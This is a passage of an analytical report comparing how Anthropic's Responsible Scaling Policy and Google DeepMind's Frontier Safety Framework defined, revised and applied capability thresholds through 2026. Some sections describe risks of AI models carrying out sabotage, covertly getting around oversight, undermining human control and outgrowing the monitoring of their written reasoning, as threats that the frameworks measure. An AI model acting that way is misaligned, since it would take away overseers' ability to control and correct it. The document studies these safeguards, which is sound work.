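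Anthropic's actual controls may be stricter than the amended standard. Any employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access then expires. These steps make theft harder for the people the standard no longer covers, but Anthropic could relax them for those people without breaching ASL-3.

The amendment changed the protection that ASL-3 required, but not the level's name or the threshold for reaching it. No model had held ASL-3 before 14 May, so no label already in use changed meaning. But someone who had read the policy in April and saw "ASL-3" on Opus 4 in May would have expected protection against most insiders.

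### Ruling out gets harder by Opus 4.6

Anthropic never moved a model up to ASL-4. Under version 2.2, it could release a model with ASL-3 protection only after confirming that the model was far enough below the next thresholds. Each such release from Claude Opus 4 through Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 therefore depended partly on ruling out CBRN-4, the next threshold for weapons.

Anthropic became less confident in ruling out thresholds over that period, most explicitly for AI research. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It had given the same warning in the system cards for Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

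Part of the difficulty comes from how Anthropic had planned to show that a model was below the threshold. If a model could not do software tasks that take two to eight hours, Anthropic could treat it as below both AI R&D thresholds without further argument. Once a model can do such tasks, someone has to judge whether it could do everything a junior researcher does, which is a much less clear-cut question.

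Anthropic responded with a new kind of document, the sabotage risk report. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 with the February announcement. AI R&D-4 requires a written case about the risks from misaligned goals, and a sabotage report includes much of the same material. The other requirement, ASL-3 security, had been in place since May 2025. Crossing AI R&D-4 would therefore have changed little in how Anthropic handled Opus 4.6, and outsiders could learn more from the report than from the finding that the model was below the threshold.

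Anthropic also handled uncertainty differently in the two cases. It could not rule out CBRN-3 for Opus 4, so it treated the model as if it had reached the threshold. It found AI R&D-4 hard to rule out for Opus 4.6, but ruled it out and wrote the report as a precaution. Both decisions can be consistent with the policy, which gives no figure for how sure Anthropic must be. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, must judge when "difficult to rule out" becomes "not ruled out".

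The evidence of growing doubt is less direct for CBRN-4, because the February announcement does not mention weapons. But by then Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biology tests, so those tests could not rule out dangerous capabilities. CBRN-4 is also harder to test than CBRN-3, because a developer can hardly recruit a state weapons programme for a trial the way it can recruit novices.

If Anthropic had failed to rule out CBRN-4, it would have had to hold the model back or meet an ASL-4 standard that its policy did not yet describe. OpenAI later faced similar pressure with Astra. A company in that position has a reason to find that a model is below the threshold, even if it tests honestly.

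The new thresholds did not separate any of Anthropic's models from one another. CBRN-3 separated Opus 4 from Sonnet 4, but it had existed without the number since October 2024. By Anthropic's own findings, no model up to Opus 4.6 reached CBRN-4 or either AI research threshold, and a level with no models in it adds nothing under the entropy measure. The AI research split did not move the uncertainty to a higher threshold, since the doubt in 2026 was about the lower of the two. The weapons split probably did, from whether a model could help a novice to whether it could help a state.

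CBRN-4 was still useful as an upper limit on ASL-3. Without it, ASL-3 would have covered every model from one that might slightly help a science graduate to one that could transform a national weapons programme. The threshold also let readers infer from ASL-3 protection that Anthropic had looked for the more dangerous ability and concluded that the model lacked it. That inference was only as reliable as Anthropic's ability to rule CBRN-4 out. On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the announcement about Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.

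## Anthropic's new thresholds of 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It keeps ASL-3 as a name for protections that Anthropic already uses, but no longer mentions ASL-4. It also separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from stronger measures that it recommends to the industry. Anthropic amended the policy four times by July, twice rewording its threshold for automated AI research. In November, it announced that it had met that threshold.

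### Why Anthropic stopped writing higher levels

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), an AI Safety Level describes only the safeguards for existing models. Anthropic found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for more capable models, so it now sets out what a developer should be able to argue, for example that a well-funded team could not cause a catastrophe with a stolen model, and leaves the choice of controls open.

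Anthropic explained the rewrite partly by saying that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models clearly came close to a threshold, but nobody could show that they had passed it. Governments had also been slow to act on AI safety, so Anthropic could not count on regulation to hold its rivals to the same standard. And a company on its own might be unable to achieve the safeguards planned for the higher levels. The think tank RAND considers its top standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and expects developers to need help from national security agencies to meet it.

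The previous policy already required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it was unclear whether it had, so ambiguity alone would not have forced a rewrite. Anthropic could follow that rule with Claude Opus 4 because it could meet ASL-3 without an unreasonable burden. At the next weapons threshold, the same rule would have required protections that Anthropic had not defined and doubted it could build. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report a related argument for the change, that such burdensome requirements gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold. Anthropic writes that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

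### What Anthropic plans alone and what it recommends

The policy now has four thresholds. The table summarises version 3.4.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plans | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
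| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' abilities, the monitoring and the overall risk in public reports | A strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a catastrophe |
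| Automated AI research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment tests, a better internal search for jailbreaks, externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering attackers backed by top-tier states, the developer's own staff up to the chief executive, and misaligned models |

The threshold for misaligned AI, which version 3.0 called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", depends partly on how a company uses its models. A model could cross the threshold without any change in its abilities if staff began to rely on it heavily and gave it access to sensitive systems. Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the framework, along with references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic does not explain these removals, and suggest that it may consider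 the risks unlikely to end in catastrophe.

The step from known to novel weapons changes Anthropic's own plans much less than its recommendations for the industry. For novel weapons, Anthropic will cover more topics with protections at least as strong as those for known weapons. It advises the industry to withstand well-staffed attackers, probably with security close to RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop states from stealing a model. Anthropic had expected CBRN-4, its old threshold for state weapons programmes, to require ASL-4. The upper weapons threshold therefore now makes less difference to what the company must do.

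Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The policy therefore requires no delay in a close race where one competitor has weak safeguards. Since April, the policy has also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances.

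### The lost promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language. Williams and Freund worry most about this change, because they think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, breaking the old promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators. Pausing to keep it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They do not expect the same effect from a report that calls the risk unacceptably high but justifies the release anyway.

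The old promise was weaker than it sounded, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund therefore describe the change as a different starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if competitors fell short, and now starts from a lower one that it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

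The two approaches would have much the same effect if Anthropic knew exactly what its competitors were doing. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. Such doubt left the stronger safeguards in place under the old rule, but now it leaves the weaker ones.

Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will copy the retreat without the new transparency that came with it, and report that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's promises. They would have liked more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can keep the risk low, it should press harder for regulation.

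Their view became more positive as they studied the policy. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use, and it promised a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguard if it could at a similar cost. They prefer openly dropping a promise to keeping it and relying on the footnote, because relying on the footnote would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also welcome the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals on which Anthropic reports its progress. Its nonbinding goals are more concrete than the undefined ASL-4.

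### Risk Reports

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released by a certain date, whereas a system card comes out with a new model. The report also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. For each threat, Anthropic describes what the models can do, its safeguards and how much risk remains. It then judges the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

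A capability threshold concerns only what a model could do, so two models on the same side of it may pose different risks if Anthropic protects one of them better. Anthropic can describe that difference in a Risk Report. It has also committed to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If a comparison with competitors is a major factor in the decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

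Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on misalignment on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Each claim has its own evidence, so a critic can accept one and reject another.

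Ratings such as "low" are harder to compare between models than thresholds are. The August report uses "low" both for the expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about and for the risk that somebody deliberately engineers a misaligned model. If Anthropic rated the risk from one model "very low" and from its successor "low", readers could conclude that the risk had risen only after checking that both ratings concerned the same threat and assumed the same safeguards.

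Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review if a report on a highly capable model omits information readers would need to judge its conclusions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review. Anthropic may keep a review requested by the Trust private. Anthropic involved outsiders before it had a highly capable model, giving METR a private version of the August report.

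### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's system cards refer to the two weapons thresholds as CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. The policy does not use these names, even in version 3.4. The earliest use appears to be in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which the web page *CB Threat Models* summarises.

CB-1 is almost the same as the earlier CBRN-3. It still concerns significant help for people with a basic technical background, but it covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 replaced CBRN-4, and Anthropic has already changed its definition once. The February wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

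| | CB-2 in February 2026 | CB-2 since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model does | Significantly helps them obtain and use a weapon | Takes the place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, from designing the agent to spreading it |
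| Possible harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic presents the new wording as a clarification. But the wording also changes the threshold itself. The required harm is smaller, which makes CB-2 easier to reach, but the model now has to replace a scarce specialist, which makes it harder. A model that greatly speeds up a capable team's work on an extreme weapon, but cannot supply the expertise the team lacks, met the February wording and does not meet the current one.

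This difference became relevant in June, when Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, according to the news site gentic.news. Anthropic's system card for the two models says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards can give well-resourced attackers significant help. That is close to what the February wording required the model to do. Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the old threshold, since the weapon also had to be far worse than COVID-19, but the old wording would have made CB-2 harder to rule out.

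Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds anyway. gentic.news argues that poor measurement biases findings towards "not crossed" and that intermediate warning levels would encourage more caution. The bias is plausible, since CB-2 is as hard to test in a realistic trial as CBRN-4 was. Protecting against novel weapons before finding that a model has reached CB-2 makes a mistaken "not crossed" finding less dangerous. It also means that Anthropic would change less about how it treats a model after finding that it had crossed CB-2.

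### What doubled progress means

Anthropic changed its AI research thresholds the most. Version 3.0 dropped AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and kept only the much higher threshold for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic therefore no longer had to rule out that a model had reached AI R&D-4, which it had found increasingly difficult by the time of Claude Opus 4.6.

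Anthropic also dropped AI R&D-4's requirement for a written case about misalignment. Risk Reports contain some of the same analysis, and Anthropic must publish them whether or not a model has reached a threshold. But Anthropic no longer has to show that the risk is acceptable before it proceeds.

Under the February wording, a model crossed the remaining threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean either that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective 2 April, confirmed the first meaning.

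In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold increase overall. Two years of such progress is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The table extends the example to a company in which AI speeds up work on algorithms but not the supply of computing power.

| Growth in one year | Computing power | Algorithms | Total | Years of normal progress |
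|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Two years of algorithmic progress in one | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Two years of overall progress in one | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

Even if doubling researchers' productivity doubled progress on algorithms, the company would get only halfway from normal progress to the threshold.

Version 3.1 also replaced the 2018 to 2024 baseline with the rate of progress Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Nobody can observe that rate, because Anthropic's researchers already use AI. The threshold also no longer depends on what a particular model could do. Anthropic crosses it if it observes or expects a doubling of progress and automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of that doubling, or if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

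Anthropic wrote on its website that the April changes did not significantly alter the substance of the policy, but it acknowledged in the policy's change log that the new definition "involves some substantive changes".

Anthropic reworded the threshold again in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest pace that Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the usual pace, but AI tools restore it. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which was enough for this part of the April definition but is not enough for the July one, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that in such a case the trend may simply continue, while the threshold is meant to capture the start of a process in which AI improves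 itself ever faster. Further acceleration must therefore now be "likely", whereas in April it was enough that it "could" follow.

The July wording is therefore harder to satisfy. It is also easier to check, because Anthropic can measure its past pace, though someone still has to judge how much of the change is due to AI. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.4 still appeared to be the current policy in mid-November.

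### Anthropic meets the AI research threshold

The table lists Anthropic's published findings from Mythos Preview onwards, but only those reported in secondary accounts of its system cards and filings. The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the July and November figures for the AI research threshold come from Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

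| Date in 2026 | Models | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 likely crossed |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | CB-1 met, CB-2 not met |
| 15 July | Models covered by the August Risk Report | Progress accelerated by a factor of less than 2 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | AI research threshold not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
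| 10 November | Expected future models | AI research threshold met |

The findings of 9 and 10 November are compatible, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of Anthropic's research. In a 2 November filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

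In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the outside evaluator METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of the report imply an acceleration of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

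METR also investigated Anthropic's more recent progress and estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic had complained that it could not tell when a model passed a threshold described in prose. The numerical threshold of 2 does not remove that difficulty here, because METR's confidence interval includes values above and below it.

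The investigation also shows how much the April clarification mattered. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, and those using Mythos 5 a few months earlier had reported about half that gain. These informal estimates, from polls and interviews, are probably too high. But if the threshold had meant doubling researchers' productivity, Anthropic would have struggled to argue in the summer that it had not crossed it.

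Allowing for expected progress is useful because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic admits that it has in the past noticed one only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's published assessment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

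Crossing the threshold changes less than the plans attached to it suggest. Anthropic had launched its security research projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company completed its goal for finding jailbreaks. The promises to delay and the strictest rule on outside review apply to highly capable models, and Anthropic has not identified any model as highly capable. The promise to delay while in the lead also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the finding could trigger that promise if competitors were far enough behind. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

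The Future of Life Institute and its chairman, Max Tegmark, responded to the announcement by condemning Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The finding gives limited support to the argument that Anthropic would be more willing to declare a threshold crossed if doing so were less burdensome, because the company had other reasons to be open. METR had published its estimate five days earlier, and a company that misleads investors before selling them shares can face legal claims.

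## Google DeepMind merges levels and then adds a lower one

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has since revised it three times. The company checks its models against thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), rather than grading them as High or Critical. At a CCL, a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 the company added a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL). A year earlier, OpenAI had removed its lower levels because they played no part in its safety work.

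### Seven thresholds in every version

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had seven CCLs. Each later version has also had seven thresholds, but the set has changed. The table traces them up to version 3.1 (2026). All are CCLs except the two marked as TCLs.

| Risk area | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
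| Weapons | Bio amateur enablement 1; Bio expert enablement 1 | CBRN uplift 1 (replaces both) | CBRN uplift 1 (reworded) | CBRN uplift 1; CBRN uplift TCL (new) |
| Cyberattacks | Cyber autonomy 1; Cyber enablement 1 | Cyber autonomy 1; Cyber uplift 1 (renamed and reworded) | Cyber uplift 1 (reworded); Cyber autonomy dropped | Cyber uplift 1 |
| AI research | Machine learning R&D 1 and 2 | Uplift 1 and autonomy 1 (renamed and reworded) | Acceleration 1 and automation 1 (renamed and reworded) | No change |
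| Manipulation | – | – | Harmful manipulation 1 (new) | No change |
| Autonomy and misalignment | Autonomy 1 | Autonomy dropped; Instrumental reasoning 1 and 2 (new) | Instrumental reasoning 1 and 2 | Stealth and situational awareness TCL (replaces both) |

Nearly every CCL's name ends in a 1, but Google DeepMind has never added a level above an existing one. In 2024 it said it might add higher CCLs, especially once models came close to the first ones.

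The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had one threshold for helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat and another for helping someone with a PhD or more develop a novel one. Version 2.0 (2025) merges these into a single threshold, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it by giving a "low-resourced actor" enough help to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. This is closer to the old non-expert threshold than to the expert one, although a biologist working alone might count as low-resourced. A well-funded laboratory would not. Two months later, Anthropic instead added a separate threshold for state weapons programmes.

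In the same revision, Google DeepMind dropped its autonomy CCL, which concerned a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. It said its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. For misuse, its threat models suggested that such a model needed ordinary security and no special safeguards when deployed. OpenAI stopped grading the same ability two months later.

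Google DeepMind added a manipulation CCL to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. A model reaches the new CCL if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory.

### Fewer figures in the thresholds

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has no figures in its thresholds, whereas earlier versions had a few.

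| Threshold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | Could significantly speed up research, for example by tripling algorithmic progress | Can speed up AI progress, or has done so, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Has sped up AI progress "substantially" compared with historical rates |
| Help with major cyberattacks | An amateur can carry out severe attacks | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold, compared with 2024 AI tools | Gives enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with no generative AI |

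In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Flynn, King and Dragan write that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. The new definitions have a narrower purpose but are less exact. There is a good argument for basing them on harm, because a model can do well on a test without making an attack more likely. The company had conceded in version 2.0 that it was unclear how far its CCLs would translate into real harm. But two evaluators could try to measure separately whether a model "cuts costs tenfold", while expected harm also depends on how many attackers there are, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

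The rewording made the cyber threshold easier to reach in one respect. The baseline for comparison is now a world without generative AI instead of the AI tools of 2024, so help that older models already gave counts towards the threshold.

For AI research, version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up progress, while version 3.0 covers only one that "has been used" to do so. A model that could double the pace of research therefore stays below the CCL until Google has used it and seen the result. The automation threshold also changed, from automating the whole research pipeline to automating the work of "any team of researchers" at Google working to improve AI capabilities. "Any team" could mean one team or all of them, and a model might be able to automate one team's work years before it could automate every team's.

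### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind assesses its models at intervals, so it sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than each CCL to identify models that might reach the CCL before the next assessment.

In version 1.0, the company quantified this safety buffer. It aimed to test its models each time their effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. The early warning tests had to be ones a model would be sure to pass before it came within one of these intervals of reaching a CCL. Later versions have no such figures, and under version 3.1 an alert threshold can be based on expert assessments as well as test scores.

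When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. Under version 2.0, the plan could also pause release or further development if suitable safeguards did not exist. Version 3.0 omits that option, although a model at a CCL still needs internal approval before general release.

The versions also differ on what happens if the model turns out to be far from the CCL. Under versions 2.0 and 3.0, the company could add assessments to determine when stronger safeguards were needed. Under version 3.1, it may update the alert threshold if it judges that the risks are acceptable and that the model's capabilities "remain distant from a CCL". It would presumably raise the threshold, since the model has already passed the old one.

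There is a case for allowing this, because an alert threshold that every new model passes gives no warning about any of them, and staff may learn to ignore it. Whether a move does harm depends on how far it goes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a CCL corresponds to 100 points on a test and that models gain up to 15 points between assessments. Any alert threshold up to 85 gives a warning at least one assessment ahead, so moving it from 70 to 80 only removes some early alarms. But if the company moves it to 95, a model that scores 90 would set off no alert, and its successor could score 105, past the CCL.

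Google DeepMind cannot make this calculation exactly, because no CCL corresponds to a known score and nobody knows how much the next model will improve. "Distant" is therefore a judgment, which the company makes about a model it may be about to release. The framework also provides for adjusting alert thresholds when fast progress has made the buffer too small, which would mean lowering them. It does not require the company to announce that it has raised or lowered a threshold. If outsiders read that a new model had not reached the alert threshold, they could not tell whether the model was weaker than its predecessor or the threshold was higher.

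### Two Tracked Capability Levels

An alert threshold shows that a model may soon be capable of severe harm. A TCL concerns harm that is less than severe, and a model at a TCL may never come near the CCL. Flynn and colleagues say TCLs should help the company spot "less extreme risks sooner". EU rules also call for developers to define tiers of risk, but the company does not give this as a reason for adding TCLs.

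A model reaches the weapons TCL if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of CBRN attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". The weapons CCL concerns the same people, so the two thresholds differ mainly in the scale of the attack. For example, help with a chemical attack on a single building might belong at the TCL, and help with a contagious pathogen at the CCL. But the framework defines neither "significant" nor "severe", whereas OpenAI puts figures on severe harm. Without such figures, two experts who agreed on what a model could do might still place it at different levels.

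The other TCL covers stealth, which is a model's ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness, which is its ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it runs in. The TCL is precautionary by definition, because a model reaches it when it has enough of both abilities that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

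The TCL's wording is almost identical to that of Instrumental reasoning 1, one of the two exploratory CCLs it replaced. The company moved the threshold to a lower category but attached more duties to it. In version 3.0, the misalignment levels were "illustrative only" and had no criteria for accepting the risk. The company wrote that it "may" monitor a model's written reasoning in high-stakes internal uses. Under version 3.1, it must periodically assess the risk from a model at the TCL, including from internal use, and must add safeguards if it finds that risk unacceptable.

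Google DeepMind dropped Instrumental reasoning 2 without a direct replacement. A model would have reached that level when monitoring its output, including its written reasoning, was no longer enough to rule out a serious loss of control. OpenAI's tests of Astra later pointed to a problem of this kind. Google DeepMind can still consider the limits of monitoring in its risk assessments, but its framework no longer has a threshold for when monitoring fails. The higher levels in this risk area are the two CCLs for AI research.

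### What each level requires

The table compares the duties at a TCL and at a CCL under version 3.1.

| Step | TCL | CCL |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the capability | Early warning tests | Early warning tests and an alert threshold |
| Develop safeguards aimed at it | Yes | Yes |
| Assess the residual risk | Yes | Yes |
| Write a safety case | No | Yes |
| Get internal approval before general release | Yes | Yes, with the safety case |
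| Get internal approval before high-risk internal use | Stealth TCL only | AI research CCLs only |
| Secure the weights | To a level the company judges adequate | To a recommended level, or another that the company judges adequate |

A residual risk assessment covers the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Google DeepMind considers how well the safeguards work, how likely misuse is and how many people will have access. For misuse, it also considers whether rival models are as capable but have weaker safeguards. If so, it may conclude that its own release adds little risk. It does not have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's or acknowledge the decision publicly, both of which OpenAI's similar clause requires.

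A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, so a reviewer can challenge particular steps instead of a general conclusion. But the framework requires only an internal governance body to review it, so this advantage depends on how independent that body is.

For weapons, most duties now begin at the TCL. If a model is below both thresholds, the company treats its risk as acceptable without further argument. At the TCL, the company must develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and get approval for general release. The CCL adds a safety case and a recommended level of security. The requirements for the stealth TCL are looser, because the company may also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

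OpenAI's move from Low to Medium triggered none of these steps. Google DeepMind's staff have work to do when a model reaches the lower level, so they have a reason to decide carefully whether it has. Coggins and colleagues had recommended something like this to OpenAI. The drawback, as with Anthropic's old higher levels, is that a company has a reason to judge a model to be just below the TCL if that lets it avoid an assessment and an approval.

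### No lower level for cyberattacks or manipulation

Google DeepMind has set no TCL for cyberattacks or manipulation, though it may add TCLs for further risks later. The gap matters most for cyberattacks, where its models had passed the alert threshold before it introduced TCLs. A model can now be well above that threshold without the company having duties similar to those at the weapons TCL. The company draws up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, but the framework does not specify what the plan must contain.

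Until September 2025, Google DeepMind had a threshold that could have served as a lower cyber level. Cyber autonomy 1 covered models that drastically reduced the cost of attacking organisations with weak security. Each such attack does less damage than an attack on a power grid, which fits the description of significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind dropped the threshold seven months before it created a category for that kind of harm.

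Google DeepMind raised its recommended security for models that reach a misuse CCL from Level 2 to a new Level 2+. Level 2 follows RAND's security levels, and the plus adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's examples include background checks, teams that look for insider threats, checks for tampering in training data and a round-the-clock security response. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, treats Level 2+ and the TCLs as the update's two main changes.

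Anthropic had done the opposite in May 2025, when it excluded staff with access to model weights from its ASL-3 security standard. The comparison is limited because Google DeepMind writes only that Level 2+ "may include" these measures, and it can accept less if a model's security matches that of similar models elsewhere. The increase applies equally to the CCLs for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, so all three still have the same security level. Only the CCLs for AI research have higher levels, Level 3 for acceleration and Level 4 for automation.

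Version 1.0 had four levels of safeguards on use, from ordinary filters to preventing all access to a dangerous capability. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind replaced these levels with one process for every misuse CCL, which it adapts to each case.

### Results for Gemini models

The results in the table come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and its model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. For the two Flash models, the table gives only the overall finding.

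| Model | Framework | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Other areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | 2.0 | Alert threshold reached; CCL undecided, later found not reached | Alert threshold reached; CCLs not reached | CCLs not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 3.0 | Alert threshold not reached | Alert threshold reached; CCL not reached | CCLs not reached |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (2026) | 3.1 | No TCL or CCL | No CCL | No TCL or CCL |
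| Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) | 3.1, through 3.7 Flash | No TCL or CCL | No CCL | No TCL or CCL |

When Google DeepMind released Deep Think, it had not decided whether the model had reached the weapons CCL. The model gave useful help at some stages of some routes to an attack but left gaps at others. The company added safeguards, supported them with an internal safety case and kept studying the question. By November it had concluded that Deep Think was below the CCL. OpenAI later had a similar doubt about Astra and concluded that the model had reached the relevant level.

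Google DeepMind has a separate label for such cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL". Unlike OpenAI's High, it states the uncertainty in the result.

Gemini 3 Pro then fell short of the alert threshold for weapons that Deep Think had reached, although it was not clearly weaker. It did significantly better on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, with a notable gain over Deep Think on questions about cloning. Its performance on a test of virology laboratory problem-solving did not change significantly. Google DeepMind explained that the new framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

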